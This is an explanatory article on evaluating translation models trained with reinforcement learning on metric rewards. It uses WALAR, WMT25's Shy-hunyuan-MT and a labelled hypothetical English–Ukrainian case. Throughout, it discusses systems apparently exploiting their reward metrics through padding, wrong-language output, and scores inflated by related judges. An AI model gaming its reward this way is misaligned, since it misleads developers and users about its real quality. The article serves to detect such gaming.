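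### Did WALAR's gains survive outside its metrics?

Liu and colleagues ran two independent checks on LLaMAX after training it with the WALAR reward, which combines MetricX, a word alignment score and a language gate. In one, Gemini 3 Flash, which had no role in the training, rated translations in over 1,400 language directions on a scale from 0 to 100. Outputs in the wrong language received the minimum score. The average rose from 57.25 to 67.03 after training. Gemini's instructions defined a score of 66 as a good translation with only minor problems.

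The drop in outputs in the wrong language explains only a small part of the ten-point gain. Their share fell from 7.67% to 4.44%, and if the recovered outputs scored about 67 each, they would add about two points to the average. Most of the gain must come from better translations, or at least from ones that Gemini rates more highly.

People compared the old and new translations for two language pairs, without knowing which model had produced which.

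| Language pair | New model better | Equal | Old model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Both results favour the new model, clearly for Kannada. Together with the Gemini scores and the rise in spBLEU, they make it very unlikely that WALAR merely taught the model to exploit MetricX. But two pairs are a small sample of 1,414 directions, and the new model was worse in almost a quarter of the Portuguese cases.

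Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on translations chosen with the same reward, but the human raters didn't evaluate its output. Only automatic metrics therefore show an advantage for reinforcement learning over this simpler method.

Human evaluation has also supported training on preference pairs. Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO presented in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), uses a QE model as a proxy for human preferences. Its developers found improvements in both automatic and human evaluation. Translation improved in all the languages of their multilingual model, including those left out of the preference training.

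### First by metrics, lower with people

WMT's 2025 competition compared a system tuned on metrics, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, with many others. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Tencent trained the system with GRPO, using rewards from xCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek-V3, which judged translations using a set of instructions called GEMBA.

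Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in 15 of 16 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking. For most languages, this ranking combined scores from MetricX, COMETKiwi, a smaller version of xCOMET, and two other language models with GEMBA instructions. Three of these five scores were closely related to the system's training rewards.

Human raters ranked the system joint first in only two language pairs. The table shows some of the pairs in which it led the automatic ranking. The raters marked errors, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Their ranking counts a human translation as an entrant, and a range of places means that the differences within it were not significant.

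| Language pair | Human ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led only one automatic ranking, was in the top group for 14 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards may explain its drop. They note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose outputs. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned of such a bias before the human ratings were available.

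Even so, Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good translator. It won ten language pairs among the openly licensed systems with at most 20 billion parameters, so its high metric scores reflected real strength, even though they wrongly ranked it first. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) also acknowledges that xCOMET and COMETKiwi can be unreliable, and it includes a human evaluation.

In Egyptian Arabic, all four systems at the top of the automatic ranking scored below 4 out of 100 with human raters. The likely cause is different here. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. QE metrics usually aren't told which variety the user asked for, so they are likely to miss this error whether or not a system was trained on them.

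Interference with learned metrics can't explain every disagreement between automatic and human rankings either. For Maasai, the organisers ranked systems only by chrF++, which isn't a learned metric, and Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first but was sixth in the human evaluation. The human ratings are unreliable, though, because no system scored above 10 and the raters often disagreed.

The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate, so a good system could be left out of the human evaluation if its wording was not the kind that metrics favor. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in the next competition, except for any obviously bad outliers that WMT chose to drop.

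### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose researchers train an English–Ukrainian translator with COMETKiwi as the reward and report a gain of four points. These invented figures are for 1,000 test sentences, with human preferences for 200 of them:

| Check | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (the reward) | 78 | 82 |
| language model judge with references | 74 | 76 |
| outputs in the wrong language | 0.5% | 3% |
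| length relative to the reference | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| chrF | 54 | 50 |
| preferred in blind comparison | 50 | 80 (70 ties) |

The judge's two-point gain is better evidence of improvement than COMETKiwi's four-point gain, provided that nobody used the judge in training or to select data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did best at comparing whole systems. But they are also open to interference. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Even an independent judge can miss the same errors as the reward, so a gain on both doesn't rule out an exploit.

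The number of outputs in the wrong language has risen from 5 to 30. That is too few to lower the averages much, but it could be the start of a collapse, so the researchers should count these outputs separately for each translation direction and at several points in training. They can't rely on the reward to detect the problem, because metrics differ in how they score untranslated text. Kocmi and colleagues found that COMETKiwi gave it an average score of only 0.23, against 0.55 for human references, whereas Liu and colleagues report a perfect MetricX-type score for a copy of the source.

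Language identifiers also struggle to distinguish similar varieties and closely related languages, and changing only the script can change the result. At WMT25, the identifier flagged the Latin-script Serbian output of 13 systems as the wrong language, mostly Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same text as Serbian once the organisers converted it to Cyrillic.

Outputs are now 15% longer than the references, up from 2%, which suggests padding. An average can hide padding and miss invented content, so the researchers should look at the whole distribution of length ratios and read the longest outputs.

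chrF, an overlap metric, has fallen by four points. If an off-target output scores about 10 instead of 54, the 25 new off-target outputs account for 1.1 of those points. The other 2.9 must come from padding, rewording or ordinary errors, which can't be told apart using chrF.

The evidence on overlap metrics is mixed. Lavie and colleagues found, to their surprise, that chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics were better than trained metrics at comparing translations of the same passage. But chrF was by far the worst at ranking the COMET-tuned system from WMT 2024. When an overlap score drops sharply, it makes sense to read the outputs rather than reject the model on that basis.

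In blind ratings, people preferred the new model 80 times and the old one 50 times. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred tests, so the average translation has probably improved. But 200 sentences would contain only about six off-target outputs, so the raters could easily miss how serious that problem is, and the model needs a language gate before anyone relies on it.

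Human ratings also contain errors. At WMT25, the correlation between raters who scored the same English–Chinese passages was only 0.23. For English–Serbian, some raters marked every word as wrong if a system used Latin script instead of Cyrillic. In 40 documents, they marked 77% of the words from one system, UvA-MT, as errors, while a second annotator who judged the translation itself marked 15%.

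The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of raters. The baseline here was the model's own SFT version, so the preference reflects reinforcement learning. If the baseline had been the original base model, as in TranslateGemma's evaluation, the same 80 to 50 result could have come entirely from SFT.
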